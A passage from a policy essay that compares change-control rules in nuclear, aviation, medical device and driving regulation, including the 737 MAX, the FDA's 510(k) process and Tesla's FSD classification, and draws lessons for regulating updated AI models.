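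Neither reason is very strong, because no new design has operated before and every design differs somehow from the last. The document does not explain which differences might have changed the balance of benefit and harm, although the guidance recommends that comparison. The ruling was also burdensome. The industry applied in July 2024, the decision took twenty months, and both Houses of Parliament then had to approve regulations to give effect to it. The Lords debated the regulations in committee in July 2026 (see Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026)).

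Other rulings have been more lenient. According to the official *Justification Application Centre Register* (2014), the uranium company Urenco asked in 2007 whether it needed a new decision to enrich uranium to higher levels. Enrichment raises the share of the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The government ruled in 2008 that this was an existing practice, enriching uranium by centrifuge. A toaster with a built-in smoke detector also counted as an existing practice, since radioactive smoke detectors were already common. But a firm that wanted to use a radioactive source to measure gas flow in household smart meters learned in 2012 that this was not an existing practice, and three months later that it was not justified.

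The law treated Rolls-Royce's reactor as new, although it was smaller than its predecessors, but did not treat Urenco's product as new even though it had become more powerful. This approach makes sense for finding activities whose health effects nobody has weighed. It would work poorly for finding activities that give people dangerous new abilities, because governments worry about highly enriched uranium mainly as a material for bombs.

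The EPR's approval shows how a regulator can plan for later versions. The justification decision, in regulation 3, also covers any development of the design so similar to the original that the balance of benefits and harms "does not materially differ". Another regulation excludes mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. EDF, which is building EPRs in Britain, can therefore improve the design without a new decision but cannot switch to that fuel. The government can also reopen any existing class of practice when important new evidence appears, even if the practice has not changed.

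### The aircraft that kept its certificate

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms that a design meets its safety standards. When the company changes the design, it can usually amend the existing certificate. But under federal regulation 14 CFR 21.19, it must apply for a new one if the FAA finds the change in design, power, thrust or weight "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation" is required.

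Another regulation, 14 CFR 21.101, sets the standards an amended design has to meet. By default, the change and every part of the aircraft it affects must meet today's standards. Unaffected parts may meet older standards instead, as may affected parts if meeting today's standards would be impractical or would add little to safety. The whole change may also meet older standards if the FAA finds that it is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must consider each change together with earlier relevant ones, which should prevent a company from dividing a large change into small ones.

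Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967 and kept amending that certificate for half a century. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher. They tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

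In the early design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The revised system could activate repeatedly based on a reading from a single sensor. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew of the change but that key certification engineers did not.

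Boeing staff warned at a 2013 meeting that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to more certification work and training requirements, according to minutes cited in a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. They proposed to present it as an addition to the speed trim system, which older 737s already had. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The FAA did not require simulator training and, at Boeing's request, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

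In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea. Five months later, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines plane, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS still had to be reviewed under the amended certificate, because it was part of the change and had to meet current standards. But the amended certificate affected what reviewers looked for. In 2019 a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, including its effects on other systems and on the crew. Engineers had assessed it in pieces, in documents that Boeing did not fully update. A new certificate would have required a more complete investigation, giving the FAA a better chance of seeing the whole function. The FAA might still have missed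 the danger, because Boeing's employees would have done much of the work on its behalf, and they assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds.

Congress dealt with both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets a company's staff approve critical design features, and it must approve the employees who do such work. Congress also told the FAA to lead an international review of the rule on changed aircraft and to revise the rule so that reviewers consider changes in the context of the whole aircraft.

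After two years, the same Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 has never had one, and Boeing had obtained an exception for the original MAX on the ground that adding one would be impractical. Two further versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them in December 2022 on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. Airlines wanted all their 737s to have similar cockpits, so the older planes in their fleets had become a reason not to modernize the cockpits of new ones.

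### Measure, baseline and first judge

Anyone who writes a change-control rule has to choose what to measure, which baseline to measure it against, and who makes the first judgment.

| Rule | What it measures | Baseline | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air pollution permits | Annual emissions | A past two-year period that the company selects | The company |
| US nuclear plants | Growth in known risks, and new types of accident or failure | The safety analysis report, as updated | The operator |
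| UK radiation practices | Balance of benefits and harms | Practices in use before 6 February 2018 or justified since | A minister, if anyone applies |
| US aircraft | Extent and significance of the design change | The certified design, with earlier changes taken into account | The FAA, relying partly on the manufacturer's staff |

A measure detects only the kind of change its drafters had in mind. The EU's rules on modified AI models, for example, are based on how much computation went into the modification. Duke's dispute has a close parallel in AI. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every million conversations, and daily conversations grow from a hundred million to a billion. A regulator who measures the rate would see no change, while one who counts incidents would see them rise from 100 a day to 1,000. A regulator who asked about new types of accident, as nuclear operators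 do, would detect a different kind of change, such as the first time a model can carry out a cyberattack that earlier versions could only describe.

A baseline that moves with each update is easy to use, because engineers know the current version best, but it lets small changes add up. American medical device regulators have had the same problem when each new device is compared with an earlier one. A fixed baseline shows the accumulated change but becomes less useful as the design moves further from the original. Few of today's 737 engineers could learn much from comparing the aircraft with the 1967 version. It would be safer to use both baselines. The owner could compare each change with the current version, and apply for a full review once the total difference from the last fully reviewed version passed a set limit. The second comparison would matter more for an AI model updated every few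 weeks, since hardly any single update would look significant.

The owner usually has to decide first whether a change needs approval, because no regulator could examine every new valve. The owner knows the machine best but also has the most to gain from deciding that nothing important has changed. Written evaluations help, but if a mistake would be hard to reverse, somebody needs to check them before the change takes effect. Duke could still fit pollution controls or close a boiler years after the repair. An AI developer that wrongly decides a revised model needs no review can't take back weights that other people have downloaded, even if it removes the model from its own servers.

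## Medical devices: comparison with an approved product and changes approved in advance

A nuclear operator compares an altered plant with the same plant before the change, but an American company with a new medical device can often compare it with a product that another company already sells. If the two are similar enough, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the new device, usually without requiring a clinical trial.

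Congress created this route in 1976, when it gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale. Devices already on the market could generally stay there, and by filing a notification under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could sell a new device that matched one of them. The older device in the comparison is called the predicate. Without a suitable predicate, a company has to take a slower route. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. For a device of low or moderate risk, the company can make a "De Novo" request. Granting the request creates a new category and a predicate for later devices. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98 per cent of reviewed devices go through 510(k).

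### The test of substantial equivalence

The new device must be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) is the agency's guide to the test, which has five steps:

1. The company identifies a lawful predicate.
2. Reviewers ask whether the new device has the same intended use. If it does not, it fails.
3. They ask whether it has the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If it does, it passes.
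4. If the technology differs, they ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device fails.
5. If it does not, the company's data must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

Suppose the predicate is a glass thermometer. An ear thermometer that detects infrared light has the same intended use but different technology. The main question is whether it measures temperature accurately. That question also applies to the glass thermometer, so the company can test the two side by side. A sensor implanted under the skin would also measure temperature, but reviewers would have to ask whether it causes infection, and comparing it with a glass thermometer could not answer that. The nuclear rule treats new types of accident separately for a similar reason.

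The House of Representatives committee behind the 1976 law wanted the FDA to read "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety and effectiveness required it, but not where a difference between devices affected neither. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* reproduces the committee's statement.

The result can depend on how broadly reviewers describe the intended use. The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, or general purpose, from its indications, the conditions and patients it is for. National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence* notes that a new indication is sometimes a new intended use. For example, a laser for removing soft tissue has much the same purpose whichever tissue it removes. But if the maker claims that it cures a particular cancer, reviewers need evidence about the disease as well as the laser.

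The 2014 guidance also rejects "split predicates", where a company matches one older device on intended use and a different one on technology. Otherwise a company could combine a familiar use with a familiar technology even though nobody had reviewed the two together.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

After clearance, the company must file a new 510(k) before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or any major change in its intended use (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), as quoted in FDA guidance). The company first decides whether a change qualifies. If not, it records its reasons and goes ahead without filing.

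The baseline for judging a change is the version that the FDA most recently cleared, not the version now on sale. Under FDA advice on an earlier draft of its guidance, a company must file for a new clearance once "the sum of the incremental changes" could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is stricter than the nuclear method, in which each change is measured against the updated analysis. But a new clearance resets the baseline, so small changes can still add up from one clearance to the next.

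Under the FDA's separate guidance on software, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its website, a company need not file for a change that only improves security against hackers or only restores the software to the specification the FDA cleared. It usually must file if the change creates a new risk of significant harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device performs clinically.

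The ordinary rule is awkward for AI because developers usually retrain a model to change its performance. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of the tumours on a set of scans, and 94 per cent after retraining. The new version may still miss some tumours that the old one found. A company that retrained its model every three months could need four clearances a year.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

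Substantial equivalence has no fixed limit comparable to the maximum radiation dose in the nuclear rule. Each device has to match its predicate, which may itself have matched an earlier device. If ordinary tests cannot detect a 10 per cent increase in the failure rate from one device to the next, the true rate after ten generations could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), even though each device looked equivalent to its predicate.

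The best-known example of a long chain is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. Its metal ball rubbed against a metal cup, which could release cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy obtained 510(k) clearance for it without a clinical trial.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA records to trace the implant's predicates, and each predicate's own predicates, back more than five decades. They found 95 devices, including 52 types of cup and 15 types of ball or sleeve. The ancestry branched because a company could cite several predicates and match different parts of its device to each.

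In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL had needed another hip operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had already withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR Acetabular Cup System* (2011) dates the start of the later recall to August 2010.

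The 95 devices in the ASR hip's ancestry gave the FDA no evidence of how long the hip would last in patients. But the ancestry does not prove that gradual drift caused the failures. DePuy also sold the ASR in Europe, where regulators did not use the 510(k) test, and a two-year trial might have missed a defect that took five years to appear.

The FDA had put metal-on-metal hips in its highest-risk class, but for decades it let companies use 510(k) because it had not issued the order requiring full approval. Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reports that Ardaugh and colleagues urged the agency to require full approval, which it did in 2016.

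The Institute of Medicine, a private body that advised the US government on health, had made a broader criticism in July 2011. At the FDA's request, its committee had studied the whole 510(k) process. It concluded that the process could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, because clearance under the law depends mainly on whether a device is equivalent to another. Nobody had systematically assessed most of the devices on sale in 1976, so showing that a new device matched one of them, or a later device cleared through such a match, did not prove that it was safe. The committee thought no adjustment could fix this, and recommended replacing the process with a system that reviewed devices both before and after sale. It stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe.

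The FDA replied that it should keep the 510(k) process, though it was open to proposals for improvement. Shapiro also defends the comparison as the right approach for most devices. That seems correct for a blood-pressure cuff or a surgical glove, because doctors have used similar products for decades and reviewers may learn more from that experience than from a small trial. The defence is weaker when the predicate has a poor record or hardly any record. A company may rely on a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, as long as neither the FDA nor a court forced it off the market.

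In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it encouraged companies to choose newer ones. Newer predicates bring the comparison closer to current medical practice, but they do not prevent drift and may lengthen the chain of comparisons. In 2019 the FDA introduced a option that is more useful here. It lets makers of some well-understood devices show that their products meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing them against a predicate.

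### Changes approved in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without another submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, some years before Congress expressly authorised them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

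Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan must describe the planned changes, give a method for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The method is the most demanding part because the company has to say in advance where new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.

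In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The company's plan allows it to reduce false alarms as long as the software detects at least as many real emergencies as before. If the company retrains the model on new data using the agreed method, and gets fewer false alarms with no loss of detection, it can release that version without a new submission.

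The company then finds that the retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The plan does not cover claims about prediction, so the company must go back to the FDA before making one. Doctors would use such a warning differently, perhaps treating a patient who still seems well, even though the retraining may have been almost the same in both cases.

A company can also break its plan without changing what the device is for. If it promised to test each version on scans from five hospitals but used scans from only two, it could not rely on the plan, however good the results. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. A plan to "improve the model as better methods become available" would be too vague for reviewers to approve.

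Congress included a safeguard against drift when it authorised these plans in December 2022. A company can update its device many times under its plan, but a later device, including a competitor's, may use as its predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not one changed under the plan.

Advance approval works well when the company can foresee the direction of a change. It is less useful when a model gains abilities nobody expected, because neither the company nor the FDA can specify tests for an ability they have not thought of. The intensive care company discovered its model's predictive ability only after retraining.

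### Decision-support software

Some medical software needs no FDA clearance. In 2016 Congress excluded programs that help health professionals make decisions, as long as they meet four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines. Its advice must be for a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

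The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The guidance keeps the four statutory conditions but relaxes how the agency applies them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The FDA had insisted that excluded software offer several options. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics thought this made developers invent alternatives even when medical guidelines supported only one treatment. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

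This is weaker than an exemption because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements, and it could start enforcing them without any new law. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes that the agency still oversees software that replaces clinical judgment or influences urgent care.

The same leniency can apply to a program that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnosis, but according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the program must not analyse the underlying scan. Many current AI models can read both text and images, so a model's regulatory status may depend on whether the developer lets it open the scan.

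The independent review condition may also become less effective as models improve. A more capable model can explain its advice more clearly, which makes it easier for a developer to say that doctors can check the reasoning. But a busy doctor may be less inclined to check it after the model has been right several hundred times. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) is about this tendency to trust a machine too readily.

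### Generative AI

MedTech Dive reports that most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, describes the difficulties with devices that do. For example, a program intended to summarise a doctor's conversation with a patient might invent a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. Producing a diagnosis would normally make the program a medical device, even though the developer intended it only to summarise.

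The paper also discusses an app that tells users whether a herb is known to interact with a drug. The FDA generally does not enforce device requirements against ordinary software of this kind, because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated purpose might also recommend a different combination of herb and drug, and it would then be directing treatment.

Such a device may also fail the substantial equivalence test. The FDA thought that even if a generative device had the same intended use as a non-generative predicate, its technology would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Its developer would then need a De Novo classification or full approval. At the time, the agency had not authorised any AI device that continued to learn after release.

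The FDA consulted further in September 2025 with a request for comments, which Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The advisory committee discussed generative devices again that November. In August 2026 the agency published a longer discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency left open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

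The discussion paper ranks a device's risk on two scales. The first runs from providing information to acting without supervision, and the second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a chatbot can move along the first scale during one conversation, starting with general information and ending with something close to an instruction.

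Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for such testing to be practical. The FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. The developer would give the device standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm its performance with real patient data, in a clinical trial, or by running it in a clinic without letting it affect care. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

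Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the discussion paper does not explain how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. A developer has to specify what a device should do before anyone can decide whether it passes. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously suggested relying on later monitoring but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Her first objection is more serious, because monitoring also needs a standard to measure performance against.

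Change control is also harder when a device depends on another company's model. The developer may update the model without consulting the device maker, who remains responsible for the device. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. For example, a hospital product could keep using one version of the model, but only while the developer still offered it. The FDA also suggests letting model developers file confidential information that device makers could cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use.

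The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but did not want the FDA to apply them to software that does not legally count as a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among lawyers about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

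### A model with no single intended use

The FDA's rules start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model is not designed for a particular purpose. In American law, intended use means the objective intent of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how they designed the product or how they distribute it. The agency said in 2024 that developers generally do not intend foundation models, the broad models on which other companies build products, for use as medical devices.

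As a result, a model can become much better at diagnosis without becoming a medical device. If version 5 can diagnose rare diseases more accurately than most doctors and version 4 could not, the FDA has no earlier clearance to compare it with, and the developer does not have to file anything. But a much weaker program needs review if its maker sells it for finding cancer. The August 2026 discussion paper does not resolve this because, as Covington points out, it does not say when a generative function counts as a device.

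The rule exists because the FDA could hardly review every product that can give medical information, including textbooks and search engines. But a developer can't avoid regulation simply by adding a disclaimer. If it connected its model to patient records and advertised it to hospitals as a diagnostic tool, the FDA could infer a medical purpose from that conduct. When a developer sells the same chatbot to students, programmers and patients, however, the chatbot's medical ability is poor evidence of what the developer intends.

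Developers usually solve this by building something narrower. In *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, Hall (2026) describes software that was derived from a foundation model and cleared by the FDA through 510(k) in September. It helps find specific abnormalities on chest X-rays, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. Reviewers can compare software like this with older X-ray programs. The FDA says it would evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model alone, so a hospital could use a model in a regulated product while the public uses the same model without any medical review.

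A company might instead seek clearance for a general medical adviser that could discuss any illness with any patient. The company would be unlikely to find a predicate with the same intended use, so it would need a De Novo classification or full approval. If the FDA granted the De Novo request, the adviser could serve as a predicate, and almost any later medical chatbot could claim the same intended use. Comparing intended uses would then exclude very few chatbots, so the FDA would have to rely on its questions about technology to distinguish a better chatbot from a new kind of device.

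## When a machine takes over a decision that a licensed person made

An AI system can draft a prescription for a doctor to sign, or it can send the same prescription straight to a pharmacy. In the second case, no doctor has decided that the patient should have the drug. The legal trigger here is autonomy, because a decision that a person used to make or check now takes effect before any person has reviewed it.

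The change matters most where a permission regime licenses people. A state tests drivers, lawyers and doctors before licensing them, and can take away their licences if they do the work badly. In the nurses' case, work passed from doctors to nurses, but a doctor remained in charge. When a machine takes over completely, nobody has passed the usual test or has a licence to lose, unless the law provides a substitute. An agent that buys goods through a customer's account does not raise this problem, because shoppers need no licence. Driving is the main example of the problem, because regulators have been arguing about it for more than a decade.

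### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. According to Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, drivers must watch the road at Levels 0 to 2. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver still has to correct it. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within its limits, such as a particular city or type of weather. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

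The levels of driving automation describe how a person and a machine divide the work, so a higher level does not mean a more skilful car. A Level 2 system may operate on busy city streets, while a Level 3 system may work only in slow motorway traffic.

California draws its legal line between Levels 2 and 3. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deploying the cars for ordinary use. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the rules the DMV completed in April 2026 for Levels 3, 4 and 5.

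### Uber's safety drivers

On 14 December 2016, Uber, without a testing permit, began offering San Franciscans rides in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind the wheel. To get a permit, a company had to pay $150, prove it had insurance and agree that a human driver could take control, according to the Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco* (2016).

Uber argued that it did not need the permit. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that could drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and expressly excluded driver-assistance systems that could not do so. Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work, pointed out in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars still needed somebody to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Teslas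 using Autopilot, which thousands of Californians drove without any permit, and said that the DMV had not explained what made Uber's technology different.

Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) reproduces the regulator's answer, sent the same day. Brian Soublet, the DMV's chief counsel, wrote that Uber was clearly testing autonomous technology. Twenty other companies had permits covering 130 vehicles, and Uber's launch would have been lawful if it had one too. The permit ensured that companies trained their test drivers, had money to pay for accidents, and reported collisions and "disengagements", when the technology had to give up control for safety reasons.

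In *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had followed the statute's drafting, addressed the wording of the definition, which Soublet's letter did not. He called Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable" because the statute's testing provisions required a person to monitor the car. If monitoring took a car outside the definition, the testing rules would not apply to any test car. Smith concluded that the legislature must have meant to cover cars whose developers were still working towards automation.

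Smith had the better argument, because Uber's reading followed the definition closely but left a whole part of the statute with nothing to regulate. However, Smith's reading makes the need for a permit depend partly on what a developer hopes to build, which is harder to establish than what the car can do today.

No court had to choose between them. Two days after the launch, Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars. McGee's *In reversal, Uber pulls its self-driving test cars from California roads* reported that the DMV maintained the cars "are autonomous vehicles", but KQED reported a narrower ground, that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The DMV offered to speed up a permit application. Uber stopped the rides and, according to Reuters' *Uber Wants a Permit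 to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017), announced the following March that it would apply.

### Tesla's driver-assistance software

In 2016 Smith had accepted that Tesla was different. Tesla did not call its cars self-driving, and its customers drove mainly to get somewhere. Both distinctions weakened in late 2020, when Tesla gave selected customers a test version of software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which could steer through city streets.

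The DMV had to decide whether FSD was driver assistance or autonomous technology, and much of its evidence came from Tesla. In a November 2020 letter quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla said that FSD could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. It added in December that the software would remain at Level 2 even after release to every customer. Hawkins reports in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos* that DMV officials also saw a demonstration in November and found that the car could not safely complete the whole task of driving.

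Officials questioned Tesla again in a call on 9 March 2021, and the California DMV (2021) later released its notes. CJ Moore, a Tesla engineer, told the officials that chief executive Elon Musk's prediction of Level 5 capability by the end of the year did not match engineering reality. He said the software could move to a higher level only when drivers intervened about once every one or two million miles. Drivers in the pilot had covered just over 153,000 miles, so even a record with no interventions would have been far too short to show that the software met this standard.

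Moore's standard measures reliability, while the SAE levels depend on what the driver is supposed to do. A company can therefore keep a system at Level 2 by telling drivers to watch the road, however rarely they need to intervene. Tesla promised in its December letter that a future version would still be Level 2, which makes sense only if the level depends on the driver's assigned role.

The DMV accepted Tesla's classification. Its director, Steve Gordon, told a state senator in January 2022 that FSD was outside the rules because it needed a human operator, but that the agency would revisit the matter. Hawkins quotes his reasons for revisiting it, which included software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022) explained the classification's practical effects.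 Waymo and other permit holders used trained test drivers and reported every crash and disengagement, while Tesla used its customers and did not have to file those reports. Steven Shladover, an engineer in the Berkeley research group that advised the DMV, told the newspaper that his group had given only technical advice and that Tesla had made its "design intent" of autonomous driving clear.

Smith now thought that Tesla needed to follow the testing rules. In Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022), he distinguished a system's functional level (what its developer thinks it can do now) from its aspirational level (what the developer hopes it will eventually do). FSD was functionally driver assistance, but Tesla was trying to turn it into an automated driver and had enlisted customers to test it. He cited a passage in the SAE standard that warns against classifying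 an automated system as driver assistance just because a person supervises it during road tests. The passage gave his argument less support because the DMV's regulations referred to an earlier edition of the standard that did not contain it.

If regulators relied on announcements, a company could easily evade the aspirational test by keeping quiet about its plans. Regulators can also look at the design and the test programme, and the California DMV has given itself broader scope to do so. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules lists evidence the DMV may use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including manufacturers' demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. This evidence could help the DMV catch a false label, but a system would not count as autonomous merely because it had become very good at Level 2.

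The DMV brought a separate case about Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in California to avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The ruling was consistent with Tesla's exemption from the testing rules, because the need for a driver both made the old names misleading and kept the cars out of the autonomous category.

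Tesla's current permits reflect the same division. The company has carried passengers around the San Francisco Bay Area since July 2025 under a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold (EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, 2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, said at the outset that Tesla could carry the public in an ordinary car with a driver but not in an autonomous one, even with a driver (ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*). The permit lists that the California DMV (2026) updated in October and November include Tesla Robotaxi LLC among the companies that may test with a safety driver, but not among those that may test without one or deploy autonomous vehicles.

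Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, proposed that ride services using Level 2 cars file some of the same reports as autonomous services. Tesla (2025) objected that this would confuse two distinct technologies and burden the commission with data of little value. That distinction also has a drawback for Tesla, because the miles its customers drive with FSD are driver assistance rather than autonomous testing. A draft of the 2026 rules required at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company could apply to test without one. Tesla's customers have driven far more than that with FSD, but the company has reported only 562 miles of autonomous testing in California since 2016, and none since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

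In neighboring Nevada, Tesla is an autonomous operator. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry announced in August, in *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), that the company could run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during the first year of its permit.

### Britain's test of safety without monitoring

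The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. Under section 1, a vehicle passes if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government assesses vehicles for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns.

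Before the government can authorise any such vehicle, it must publish safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. After authorisation, a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally has immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance. The user must still take over if the car gives enough warning.

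Uber's cars of 2016 would have failed this test because they were not safe without somebody watching. Uber could still have tested them legally in Britain, where ordinary traffic law lets a company test such a car if it has insurance, the car is roadworthy and a driver is ready to take control. Uber's argument would therefore have succeeded there, but its employee would have remained legally responsible as the driver.

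The British test is better for deciding when people may stop watching the road, because the company has to show that the car is safe without them. California's older definition refers to capability but not safety, so Smith could argue in 2022 that FSD was already capable of driving unmonitored, though not safely. Britain's approach is less useful for supervising development, and a company can stay outside the scheme by designing its car for supervised use only. The Act limits the benefit of doing so by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself unmonitored.

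### Legal forms and legal advice

Most American states prohibit anyone without a law licence from giving legal advice or preparing legal documents for others. But people have always been free to handle their own legal affairs with the help of books and forms, so it is harder to tell whether software has started practising law than whether a car has somebody watching the road.

In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com* (2011), customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, which sold legal documents online. Some were blank forms that customers filled in themselves. For others, including wills, customers answered questions on a website. Software chose later questions based on earlier answers and put the information into a template. LegalZoom's employees checked the result for errors such as misspelled names, then printed and mailed it.

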